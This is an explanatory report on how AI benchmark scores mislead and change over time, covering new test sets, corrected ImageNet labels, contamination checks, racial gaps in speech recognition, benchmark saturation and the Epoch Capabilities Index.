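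How similar the rates of progress look on the original and new images depends on the scale. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, the share of wrong answers fell by 61 percent on the original images and 50 percent on the new ones. In log-odds, the gain was about 9 percent smaller on the new images. The progress was real on all three scales, but it looks faster on the new images only when measured in percentage points.

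Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it rarely moves a score by more than one point. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They also built two more test sets from the same pool, which showed how much the choice of images affects accuracy. On average, 73 percent of crowdworkers had picked each image in the main new set as an example of its category, compared with 85 and 93 percent in the other two sets. Compared with the original images, accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main set, 3.2 points lower on the 85 percent set and 2.1 points higher on the 93 percent set. The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets.

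This does not fully explain the drop. Crowdworkers picked the original validation images 71 percent of the time, almost the same rate as for the main new set, so by this measure the two sets should have been about equally hard. Recht and colleagues also could not rule out that years of reuse had raised every system's score by the same amount, which would not change the slope of the line.

### Unusual photographs and misleading sentences

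ObjectNet, which researchers at MIT and IBM released in 2019, was meant to differ from ImageNet, whereas ImageNetV2 was meant to resemble it. Crowdworkers photographed household objects in their own homes, from angles and against backgrounds that the researchers assigned, so a chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom. Systems scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet in the categories that both include. Photographs on the web mostly show objects the usual way up and in the usual places, and systems had evidently come to rely on that.

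A few of ObjectNet's labels may also be unfair, because the photographer knows what the object is even if nobody else could tell from the picture. But mislabelled images probably account for only a small part of a drop that large. According to one 2026 estimate, at least 436 of 18,574 ObjectNet pictures are mislabelled, or about 2 percent.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang made a similar test for reading comprehension in 2017. They added a sentence to each SQuAD paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about which town hosted a 1932 conference, the added sentence might be about another town that hosted a 1948 congress. The average F1 of sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36, while the human score fell by only about 13 points. Many systems had apparently learned to look for a sentence that shares words with the question, which works on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs because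 few of them contain a misleading sentence like this.

Decoy sentences are rare in real text, so an F1 score of 36 with them is no better than 75 without them as an estimate of how well systems read. The test does show that the original score depended on the absence of decoys. Later systems scored higher both with and without decoys, but decoys still cut the F1 score of Alibaba's January 2018 system by more than a third.

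### Corrected ImageNet labels

A new test set doesn't show whether the old answers were right. Beyer and colleagues checked them in 2020, in a relabelling called ReaL. Several models proposed categories for each validation image, and human raters accepted or rejected each proposal. In 2022 Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the top systems' answers that were still marked wrong and judged roughly half of them to be correct.

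Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch and describe the result, ReImageNet, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators worked through related categories together, rewrote unclear definitions and drew a box around every object that a person would notice at once. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. More than one category was correct for 33.3 percent of the images, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from the 1,000 categories.

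Some of the errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled as a pier, but others take research to find. The annotators traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the snake as a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same.

The corrections changed some systems' scores much more than others. The table covers the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet category. Its last column covers only those with a single correct category and a wrong original label. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text. SigLIP2 was trained on pictures with captions. DINOv3 and EVA-02 were further trained on ImageNet's own labels.

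| System | Original labels (%) | ReImageNet labels (%) | Gain (points) | ReImageNet labels, where the original was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 5.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0 | 77.0 | 6.1 | 45.7 |
| SigLIP2 (largest) | 86.7 | 89.0 | 2.3 | 42.6 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 1.2 | 35.9 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 0.1 | 35.6 |

The new scoring accepts any correct category when an image has several, so every system's score should rise. Oddly, EVA-02 gained almost nothing, probably because the old scoring had given it credit for wrong answers.

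Of the 48,114 images, 4,150 had a wrong original label, so a system that only named objects really in the picture could score at most 91.4 percent on the original labels. EVA-02 scored 91.3 percent, even though it named a correct category for only about 97 percent of the images whose original label was right. Those images can account for at most 42,570 of its roughly 43,940 answers that matched the original labels. For the other 1,370 or more, about a third of all the wrongly labelled images, EVA-02 must have given the same wrong answer as the original label. With 1,000 categories to choose from, that is far too many for coincidence. EVA-02 had presumably learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, from training on more than a million ImageNet labels, which helps to explain why top-1 accuracy flattened at around 91 percent.

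The new labels are not perfect either. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and they could see models' suggestions while labeling, which may have biased them towards answers that models tend to give. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares ReImageNet with ReaL and finds that they agree on only 86 percent of images about whether the original label is right. The original labels are wrong for 15.7 percent of images according to ReaL and 11.1 percent according to ReImageNet, leaving out images where the annotators were unsure. Some of EVA-02's supposed errors may therefore be correct answers that the annotators missed.

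Correction had a bigger effect on Switchboard, where Faria and colleagues' changes to the transcripts and scoring rules cut the error rate of IBM's 2021 system by two points, or almost half. Progress after 2017 may therefore have been faster than it appeared. The record error rate fell from 5.1 percent in 2017 to 4.3 percent in 2021, or by 16 percent. If two points of each score were spurious, the real error rate would have fallen from 3.1 to 2.3 percent, or by 26 percent. Nobody has rescored the 2017 system with these changes, so the 26 percent figure is only an illustration.

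### Harder tests made from old failures

When systems approach the maximum score on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the items that systems still get wrong. This method also selects items whose answer key is wrong, because good systems fail those more reliably than they fail difficult pictures.

Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet's validation images, and all 66 failed on 1,892 of them. Among those that ReImageNet's annotators could decide on, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of all images. All 66 classifiers failed on about 21 percent of wrongly labelled images, but on less than 2 percent of correctly labelled ones. Only 11 percent of the shared failures were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the maker of a hard benchmark would want.

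ImageNet-Hard is a published benchmark made in this way. Its makers kept images that CLIP, a well-known model, could not classify even after zooming in on 324 parts of each one. About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32 percent of the images he could check in that half had no correct answer in the key. The makers had removed more than 2,000 doubtful images and estimated that 14.7 percent of the remaining labels were wrong.

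How much the wrong labels lower the scores depends on the scoring rule. If the answer key keeps the original labels and adds the correct categories, the best model's accuracy on this half rises from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. If the key includes only categories that are in the picture, and images without any are left out, its accuracy rises from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. Under this stricter rule, the model gains credit for correct answers that the old key rejected, but loses nearly as much for answers that matched a wrong label. None of the top ten models moved by more than two places in the ranking under this rule.

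Careful checking can prevent the problem. ImageNet-A also consists of pictures that a model got wrong, but people then kept only those that clearly showed a single object. In a sample labelled by one annotator, about 10 percent had a wrong label, no more than in ImageNet itself. The sample was small, and the annotator could not decide on 60 of its 200 images.

Humanity's Last Exam also left out questions that leading models could answer, so the same thing could have happened there. But Guo's experiments cover only pictures and questions about pictures, so they do not show how many of that exam's answers are wrong. If some are, the first scores were too low, and models' scores will level off below 100 percent.

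### Newly written questions and contamination

Contamination is hard to detect from outside, because few people can inspect a language model's training data. But anyone can test for it by writing new questions that no model has seen, of the same kind and difficulty as those in the benchmark. A model that has memorised the old answers should do worse on the new questions.

Researchers at the company Scale AI made a new version of GSM8K in 2024. GSM8K is a set of primary-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The new version, called GSM1k, has about 1,200 problems that people wrote in the same style, and the researchers kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored about the same on both sets. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact wording of GSM8K's problems, which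 suggests that those problems were in their training data.

Comparing many models is important because a remade test can accidentally be harder than the original, as ImageNetV2 probably was. A harder test should lower every model's score. If one model drops from 90 to 89 percent and another from 90 to 82, difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation, and the second model is the one to suspect of contamination. The GSM1k results suggest that contamination inflated some models' scores but was not the main reason the best scores on GSM8K rose. They are weak evidence about MMLU or GPQA, whose questions and answers are also public.

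Rewording existing questions is an easier check. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. They presented every question in 24 versions, with changes such as a paraphrase, different solved examples or stray characters. The models did not do consistently better on any one version, which the researchers take as a sign that contamination had little effect. This result is weaker evidence than a twin provides, because a model that has learned the answer to a question may well still give it when the question is paraphrased.

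### Speakers whom an average hides

A benchmark may also represent some people better than others. The usual speech benchmarks give one error rate for all speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) compared how well commercial services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft transcribed clips from interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matched by age, gender and clip length.

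Across the five services, the average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft's service, the best of them, had rates of 27 and 15 percent. These averages understate how often a transcript was useless. The error rate was above 50 percent on 23 percent of clips from Black speakers and 1.6 percent of clips from white speakers.

The researchers then compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, such as "and then a lot of the". The error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers, at 13 percent versus 7 percent for Microsoft's system. Vocabulary and grammar therefore can't explain the gap, which leaves pronunciation and rhythm. Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause is too little training audio from Black speakers.

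Region might explain part of the gap, since the white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States. But clips with more features of African American Vernacular English also had more errors. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, the median error rate was 20 percent, close to the rates at the two California sites.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, by Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), compares speakers from a single region, the Pacific Northwest. Four commercial services, tested in 2022, had average error rates of 20 percent for Black speakers and 15 percent for white speakers, though IBM's service did equally well for both groups. The test was small, with four people in each group reading single words inside a fixed sentence.

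*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, using improved systems. Nine openly available models were run on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences, and Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5 percent for Black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers.

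Wav2Vec2, an older model trained on audiobooks, had an error rate of 41.6 percent for Black speakers and about 26 percent for the group it recognised best. Qwen3-ASR's error rate was about 80 percent lower for Black speakers and about 89 percent lower for the best-recognised group. The gap shrank from 15 percentage points to less than 6, but the ratio between the two rates grew from 1.6 to 3, so transcripts of Black speakers now have about three times as many errors as those of white speakers.

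The largest Whisper model had error rates of 10.2 percent for Black speakers and 9.4 percent for white speakers, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Qwen3-ASR had a larger gap between the two groups but was still more accurate for Black speakers than Whisper was.

Error rates are even higher in some everyday settings. In *Decoding disparities* (2024), Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues tested transcription services on conversations between nurses and patients at home. Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (2026).

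### Does reliability come with accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that language models show these weaknesses on tasks they have not yet mastered, and that the weaknesses will fade as scores rise. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions of it. Across their models and benchmarks, accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variation in robustness.

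On the easy task of deciding whether a film review is positive, the models were right 95 to 97 percent of the time. They gave the same answer to every version of the prompt for 81 to 94 percent of the reviews. If their errors had fallen at random across the versions, that figure would have been only 33 to 54 percent. Their errors therefore depended more on the review than on the wording of the prompt.

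Some of the image results show the same pattern. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a test with small pictures in ten categories. The oldest system tested scored 12.5 points lower on the new pictures, and the best scored 2.9 points lower.

But the reply holds only for small changes. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test misleading sentences, new kinds of material or any closed commercial model. Their measure also counts a model as robust when it repeats the same wrong answer 24 times. On ImageNet, greater accuracy did much less to reduce the drop on new images than it did on CIFAR-10. PNASNet was 26 points more accurate than AlexNet on the original images, but it still lost 10.7 points on the new ones, compared with 12.5 for AlexNet. If the line that Recht and colleagues fitted continued, a system with a perfect score on the original images would get about 91 percent on the new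 ones.

The speech results include clearer exceptions. Of the nine models, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest differences in error rate between accents on recordings of volunteers reading sentences. In moderate background noise, its error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8 to 11.3 percent, while its rate for Canadian accents did not rise.

From the small to the largest version of Whisper, the overall error rate on the same collection fell from 16.6 to 11.0 percent, but the rate for Indian accents rose from 17.6 to 19.0 percent, an increase that a chart of record overall error rates would not show. The largest version sometimes wrote words that nobody had said, and in one case it repeated "the 1st day of" over and over.

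## How long benchmarks lasted before human scores were passed

AI systems needed more than 15 years to pass the human score on some early benchmarks and less than one year on several later ones. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, described this time falling from decades to a few years. *Dynatask* (2022) reports that benchmarks had been saturating faster and faster, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says the whole cycle takes months.

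The table lists eleven benchmarks in order of release. Any score above the human baseline counts as passing it. Where several human scores exist, the table uses the most widely quoted one. The last column marks the disputed rows.

| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline | First score above it | Crossing time | In dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | about 0.2% error | not by January 2017 | over 18 years | human score is a rough estimate |
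| Switchboard | 2000 | 5.9% WER | October 2016 | 16 years | about 18 years with IBM's human score |
| ImageNet challenge | 2010 | 5.1% top-5 error | February 2015 | 5 years | 7 years with two annotators combined |
| LibriSpeech, clean recordings | April 2015 | 5.8% WER | December 2015 | 8 months | crowdworkers, not professionals |
| SQuAD, F1 | June 2016 | 91.2 | September 2018 | 27 months | 19 months on exact match |
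| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | about June 2019 | 14 months | crowdworkers had little practice |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | May 2018 | 89.5 | March 2019 | 10 months | – |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | December 2020 | 20 months | people still led on five of eight tasks |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8% | December 2023 | 39 months | human score estimated; system had 32 attempts |
| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | 68% | October 2022 | none | average raters, not the best ones |
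| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | about 70% | September 2024 | 10 months | – |

*Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) lists a best error rate of 0.21 percent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. That is 21 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, one more than the estimated 20 for humans.

The three oldest benchmarks lasted much longer than the others before human scores were passed, but the time hasn't kept falling. The median is 12 months for the four benchmarks released from 2015 to 2018 and 15 months for the four released since. These eight benchmarks were hand-picked and are too few to establish a trend.

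Human scores on Switchboard and ImageNet took a long time to pass partly because both benchmarks came out before deep neural networks had succeeded on them. The networks' first successes came in 2011 on Switchboard and 2012 on ImageNet. After that, systems took about five years to pass Microsoft's transcribers and less than two and a half years to pass the ImageNet annotator. Later benchmarks came out when the method already existed, so systems would pass human scores on them sooner after release even if progress were no faster.

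By the table's rule, systems took about 14 months to pass the human score on GLUE and 20 on SuperGLUE. Two often-repeated claims are therefore wrong by that rule. Kiela and colleagues wrote that GLUE "saturated within a year", and Contextual AI wrote in 2023 that SuperGLUE saturated even faster. Contextual AI may have meant that systems came close to the human score, since Google's T5 was within a point of it five months after SuperGLUE's release.

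The release date can be unclear too. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) dates the ImageNet collection to 2009, a year before the first challenge, while the list of categories on which the annotator was tested dates from 2012. Depending on the starting date, systems took anywhere from under three years to about six to pass the human score. The timing also depends on when someone measures a human score. GLUE had no overall human score for most of its first year, and systems passed Nangia and Bowman's score within weeks of its publication.

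### The chart of Kiela and colleagues

The idea that benchmarks fall ever faster owes much to one chart. Kiela and colleagues drew it in 2021 to argue for Dynabench, a website where people write questions that current models get wrong. Contextual AI updated it in 2023, and Our World in Data republished the new version with twelve benchmarks. For each score, the chart plots

(score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

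For each benchmark, the starting score, which is the best one in the paper that introduced it, appears at −1 and the human score at 0. On GLUE, the starting score was 70.0 and the human score 87.1, a gap of 17.1 points. The best score of May 2019, 83.9, was 3.2 points below the human score, so it appears at −3.2/17.1, or −0.19. The July 2019 score of 88.4 appears at +0.08.

Because each curve covers the same height, progress looks faster on benchmarks that started with a smaller gap. GLUE's gap of 17 points closed in 14 months and MMLU's gap of 46 points in 39 months, both at about 1.2 points a month, but GLUE's curve is almost three times as steep. A point on GLUE isn't the same amount of progress as a point on MMLU, so the similar rates don't prove that progress was equally fast.

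The choice of starting score matters for ImageNet as it does for SQuAD. If ImageNet's curve starts with the 2010 winner, AlexNet's result is at −0.49, about halfway to the human score, and reaching the human score takes five years. Starting with AlexNet puts its result at −1 and shortens that time to less than three years.

The choice of human score matters at least as much. Codex passed the average rater on BIG-Bench Hard in 2022, but the 2023 chart still shows models well below the human score, presumably because it uses the best raters, who scored about 94 percent. For MMLU, the chart has to use the estimate for specialists. GPT-3's first result of 44 percent was already above the crowdworkers' 35 percent, so with their score the formula would put the start of the curve at +1.

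The three oldest benchmarks on the chart test handwriting, speech and photographs, while the nine released since 2016 all test language, mathematics or programming. The chart therefore doesn't show whether later benchmarks were passed faster because progress sped up or because language tests are quicker to pass. It also omits LibriSpeech, a speech benchmark on which a system beat crowdworkers after eight months in 2015.

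### Why newer benchmarks can look short-lived

Newer benchmarks such as GPQA came out when strong models already existed. Codex was older than BIG-Bench Hard, which explains how that test's crossing time can be zero. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reproduce a chart from the *International AI Safety Report* in which scores on PhD-level science questions rise from 33 to 70 percent within 15 months, but GPQA was only 10 months old when o1 passed the specialists. The chart probably dates scores by each model's release, which would make its first points older than the benchmark.

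Benchmark makers also decide how far the models of the day start below human scores, and for SWAG and HellaSwag they did so by filtering the wrong answers. SWAG, released in August 2018, asks which of four endings best continues a description of a scene. Its makers had a language model write wrong endings and used other programs to discard those that were easy to spot. BERT scored 86.3 percent two months later. According to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), one crowdworker scored 82.8 percent and a vote of five scored 88.0, so BERT had passed the single worker but not the group. SWAG's makers then used BERT in the filter to build a harder version, HellaSwag, on which the best models struggled again.

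*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends that the leading models score between 0.1 and 10 percent on a new benchmark when it is released. Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, suggests aiming for questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times as good. If benchmark makers follow this advice, models could take longer to pass human scores even if AI progress does not slow.

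A list of crossing times also leaves out benchmarks on which systems have not yet passed human scores, which can make crossing times seem to be getting shorter when they are not. Suppose half of all benchmarks always take one year to pass and the other half always take ten. By 2026, systems would have passed all the benchmarks released in 2010, in an average of 5.5 years. Of those released in 2020, they would have passed only the one-year benchmarks, so the average would be one year.

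*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) avoids part of this problem by including benchmarks that models still did badly on. It covers 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used, and counts one as solved if a model scored at least 80 percent. Models had solved 27. The other 25 consisted of 15 from 2025, eight from 2024 and two older tests of video understanding.

Deveci and Ataman take this as a sign of rapid saturation, and it suggests that models now pass 80 percent on most such benchmarks within a year or two. It doesn't show that saturation has sped up, because if benchmarks had always lasted two years, the unsolved ones would always have been less than two years old. The 80 percent mark also isn't a human score, and the sample contains only benchmarks that three companies chose to report. They also found that companies tend to stop using a benchmark once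 their models do well on it.

Developers might report mainly the benchmarks on which their models do well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities once from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and once from benchmarks they had not. The two estimates differed by about two months of progress, not much more than if the benchmarks had been split at random. This suggests that selective reporting has not inflated recent scores much, but the comparison leaves out benchmarks on which nobody ran the models.

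Many benchmarks fall out of use because researchers lose interest. In the Story Cloze Test, a system picks the right ending for a four-sentence story. In October 2019 the best systems were still well behind people, though the test was several years old and had plenty of data. The latest entry on its leaderboard was more than a year old. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* compares the release years of many benchmarks with the gap between people and the best system on each, and finds no statistically significant trend. Newer benchmarks did tend to have larger gaps, perhaps only because researchers had worked on them for less time.

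*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the research community collectively determines which tests count as measures of progress. Editors of progress reports then choose among those tests. The team behind the AI Index, Stanford's yearly report on AI, examined about 50 benchmarks and printed just over 20, according to an interview published by Stanford HAI as *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*. The team left some out because scores had barely moved, so the report's readers saw fewer flat curves than the team did.

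### Thousands of score records

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, by Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, covers 3,765 vision and language benchmarks, using results from Papers With Code, a website that gathered scores from research papers. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51 percent, had results from three or more dates. The rest had too few to show meaningfully how the record score changed over time, which gives an idea of how unusual the famous benchmarks are.

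To compare shapes, the researchers kept only curves with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, about one benchmark in six. A benchmark can have several curves if papers report more than one metric. A program rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 and sorted the curves into three groups by shape.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
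| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The stretching removes the actual scores, so a curve that levelled off at 60 percent looks the same as one that levelled off at 99 percent. The 378 plateaus therefore include tests that were nearly mastered as well as tests that stalled or were abandoned. The study also has no human scores, so it can't show how long people outscored AI.

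No more than half of the best-documented benchmarks had steady growth like ImageNet's. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on particular tasks is hard to predict and prone to sudden bursts.

Missing results may have distorted some of the shapes. If the database lacks two intermediate records, steady growth can look like a burst. The researchers checked 365 papers that cited a sample of benchmarks, found 14 with new record scores, and estimated that the website had captured about a third of all record results. With only 14 such papers, the true share could be from about a fifth to a half.

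Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22 percent also appeared in as many papers as the rest combined. The benchmarks in the table of crossing times are popular ones on which many teams were trying to set records, so they are a poor guide to how long an average benchmark lasts. Systems may already be able to pass the human score on many neglected benchmarks that nobody has run them on.

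### An index of saturation

Studies define saturation differently. Deveci and Ataman set the threshold at 80 percent, and Krakauer sets it at 90 percent. Krakauer also measures how much scores vary among models from the same period. As that variation disappears on one test after another, the set of informative benchmarks changes, which makes long-term comparisons difficult.

Akhtar and colleagues built an index on the same idea. It compares the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅, both written as fractions:

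R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

SE = √[ *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m* ]

Here *m* is an "effective" number of test items, which the researchers set to the square root of the actual number. S is 1 when the models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows.

If a benchmark has 10,000 items, and the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth-best 90 percent, the effective number of items is 100 and SE is √(0.000736 + 0.0009), or about 0.040. R is then 0.02/0.040, or about 0.49, and S is about 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues class this as high saturation, which starts at 0.7, while very high saturation starts at 0.9.

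If the formula used all 10,000 items rather than the square root of that number, SE would be ten times smaller, the two-point gap would be almost five standard errors, and S would be practically zero. By ordinary statistics, the best model on this benchmark is still distinguishable from the fifth. The researchers used the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise never count as saturated.

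Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation on the index, 14 of them very high. Replacing the square root of the number of items with the number itself left the benchmarks in nearly the same order, but only 18 percent kept the same grade on the index's five-grade scale. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, even if that score is low. If the top model scored 46 percent and the fifth scored 45 on the same 10,000 items, S would be 0.98, higher than for the benchmark with scores of 92 and 90. Models may therefore have stalled for now on some of the 29 tests.

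Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The index was high for 54.5 percent of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 percent of those released in the previous two years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues still name age as one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, because it stood out in a regression that considered several properties together. The other is test size, with larger tests less saturated. That result is partly built into the index, since a larger test has a smaller SE and so a lower S for the same gap.

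The small difference between young and old benchmarks could mean that tests now lose their usefulness quickly, but it may also result from how the researchers chose the benchmarks. They required most of them to appear in at least five reports from major developers. A test less than two years old can meet that requirement only if developers adopt it quickly, so the young benchmarks in the study had already received unusual attention.

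Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private doesn't slow saturation, because public and private benchmarks had similar results. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show whether privacy helps. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true rate for private benchmarks could plausibly be anything from 7 to 93 percent.

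## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can distinguish between models for only a few years. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. To measure progress over a longer period, researchers have to link easier and harder benchmarks using models tested on both.

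*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which used 41 benchmarks by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### How the index works

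The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score, as a fraction, is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is a logistic curve, so the log-odds of the score are *α*(*C* − *D*). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope, *α*, determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning programs. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but to go from 20 to 80 percent, a model must gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

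Suppose that three models have taken two benchmarks, and only Model B has taken both.

| Model | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | – | 73% |

Suppose both slopes are 0.1 and the older benchmark's difficulty is 110. Model A scored 50 percent on it, so A's capability is also 110. Model B scored 88 percent, which has log-odds of about 2. Dividing 2 by 0.1 gives 20, so B's capability is 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at 130. B's 27 percent on the newer benchmark has log-odds of about −1, so that benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above B's capability, at 140. Model C scored 73 percent on the newer benchmark, which puts its capability 10 points higher still, at 150. C is therefore 40 points ahead of A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

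That result depends entirely on Model B. If B had scored 92 percent on the older benchmark instead of 88, C's lead over A would be about 44 points. Scores near the ends of the scale are even less reliable. In this example, going from 98 to 99 percent adds 7 points to a model's capability, while going from 50 to 51 percent adds only 0.4, so a few errors in an answer key could greatly change the result for a very good model. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment, are between 10 and 90 percent.

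With real data the slopes are unknown too, so a program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the scores. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would change none of the predicted scores, so the scale has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 20 percent more capable than one at 125.

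The program doesn't use a model's release date or the computing power that went into it, so an upward trend in the index comes from the scores themselves.

### The record since 2022

The table shows some of the models that set a record on the index. The values up to 2025 are from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the value for GPT-6 Astra is from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition of the index. The last column is the average rise since the row above.

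| Model | Released | ECI | Plausible range | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7–129.5 | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – | 16 |

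The record rose by about 10 points a year on average between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but most of that rise came after April 2024. It has risen by about 15 points a year since that month. Epoch AI's later fit, with data to September 2026, gives about 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress did not clearly speed up a second time.

The early values are the least certain. GPT-4's range is 18 points wide, partly because GPT-4 is far from GPT-5, one of the two models that fix the scale, so the flat year after GPT-4 could be partly noise. Values also change slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data, even for models with no new scores. The index moved to a new statistical method in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so later editions may not match this table exactly.

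The index contains very little information about the years from 2010 to 2020. Only four of the 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* date from before 2019, and the oldest, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, is from 2016. None is a standard test of image recognition or speech transcription.

Adding ImageNet to the index would not solve this. Some general models have been tested on ImageNet, so a program could use their scores to link it to the other benchmarks. But EVA-02, a specialised image model, beat GPT-5.4 by a wide margin on ImageNet's original labels. On that evidence, the index would have to rate EVA-02 as far more capable, even though it cannot answer a written question. A single scale makes sense only for systems that attempt broadly the same range of tasks.

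### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI estimates that the record grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found that growth sped up that month. Its researchers fitted two joined straight lines to the record-setting models and used software to find where the lines met. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 of the paper's units a year, or from roughly 8 to 16 ECI points. The two estimates use much the same data, so they do not confirm each other.

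On its own, the fit is weak evidence of a speed-up, because a program that is free to choose the date of a bend can find one in random noise. When the researchers tested their method on simulated data with steady progress, it found a speed-up in 38 percent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. In the real data, the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, just below the doubling that the researchers had set as their threshold.

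Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a better test, because it judged curves by how well they predicted later models. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a single straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and measured each curve's errors over the following six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. They also varied which models they included, for example by using only the main numbered releases of three large developers.

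Curves that sped up predicted better than a single straight line from 2023 onwards on three of four measures: the ECI; an index built from mathematics benchmarks; and the time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for other models, predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoother curves did nearly as well, so the data do not show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

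The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code, and developers may not have trained their models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

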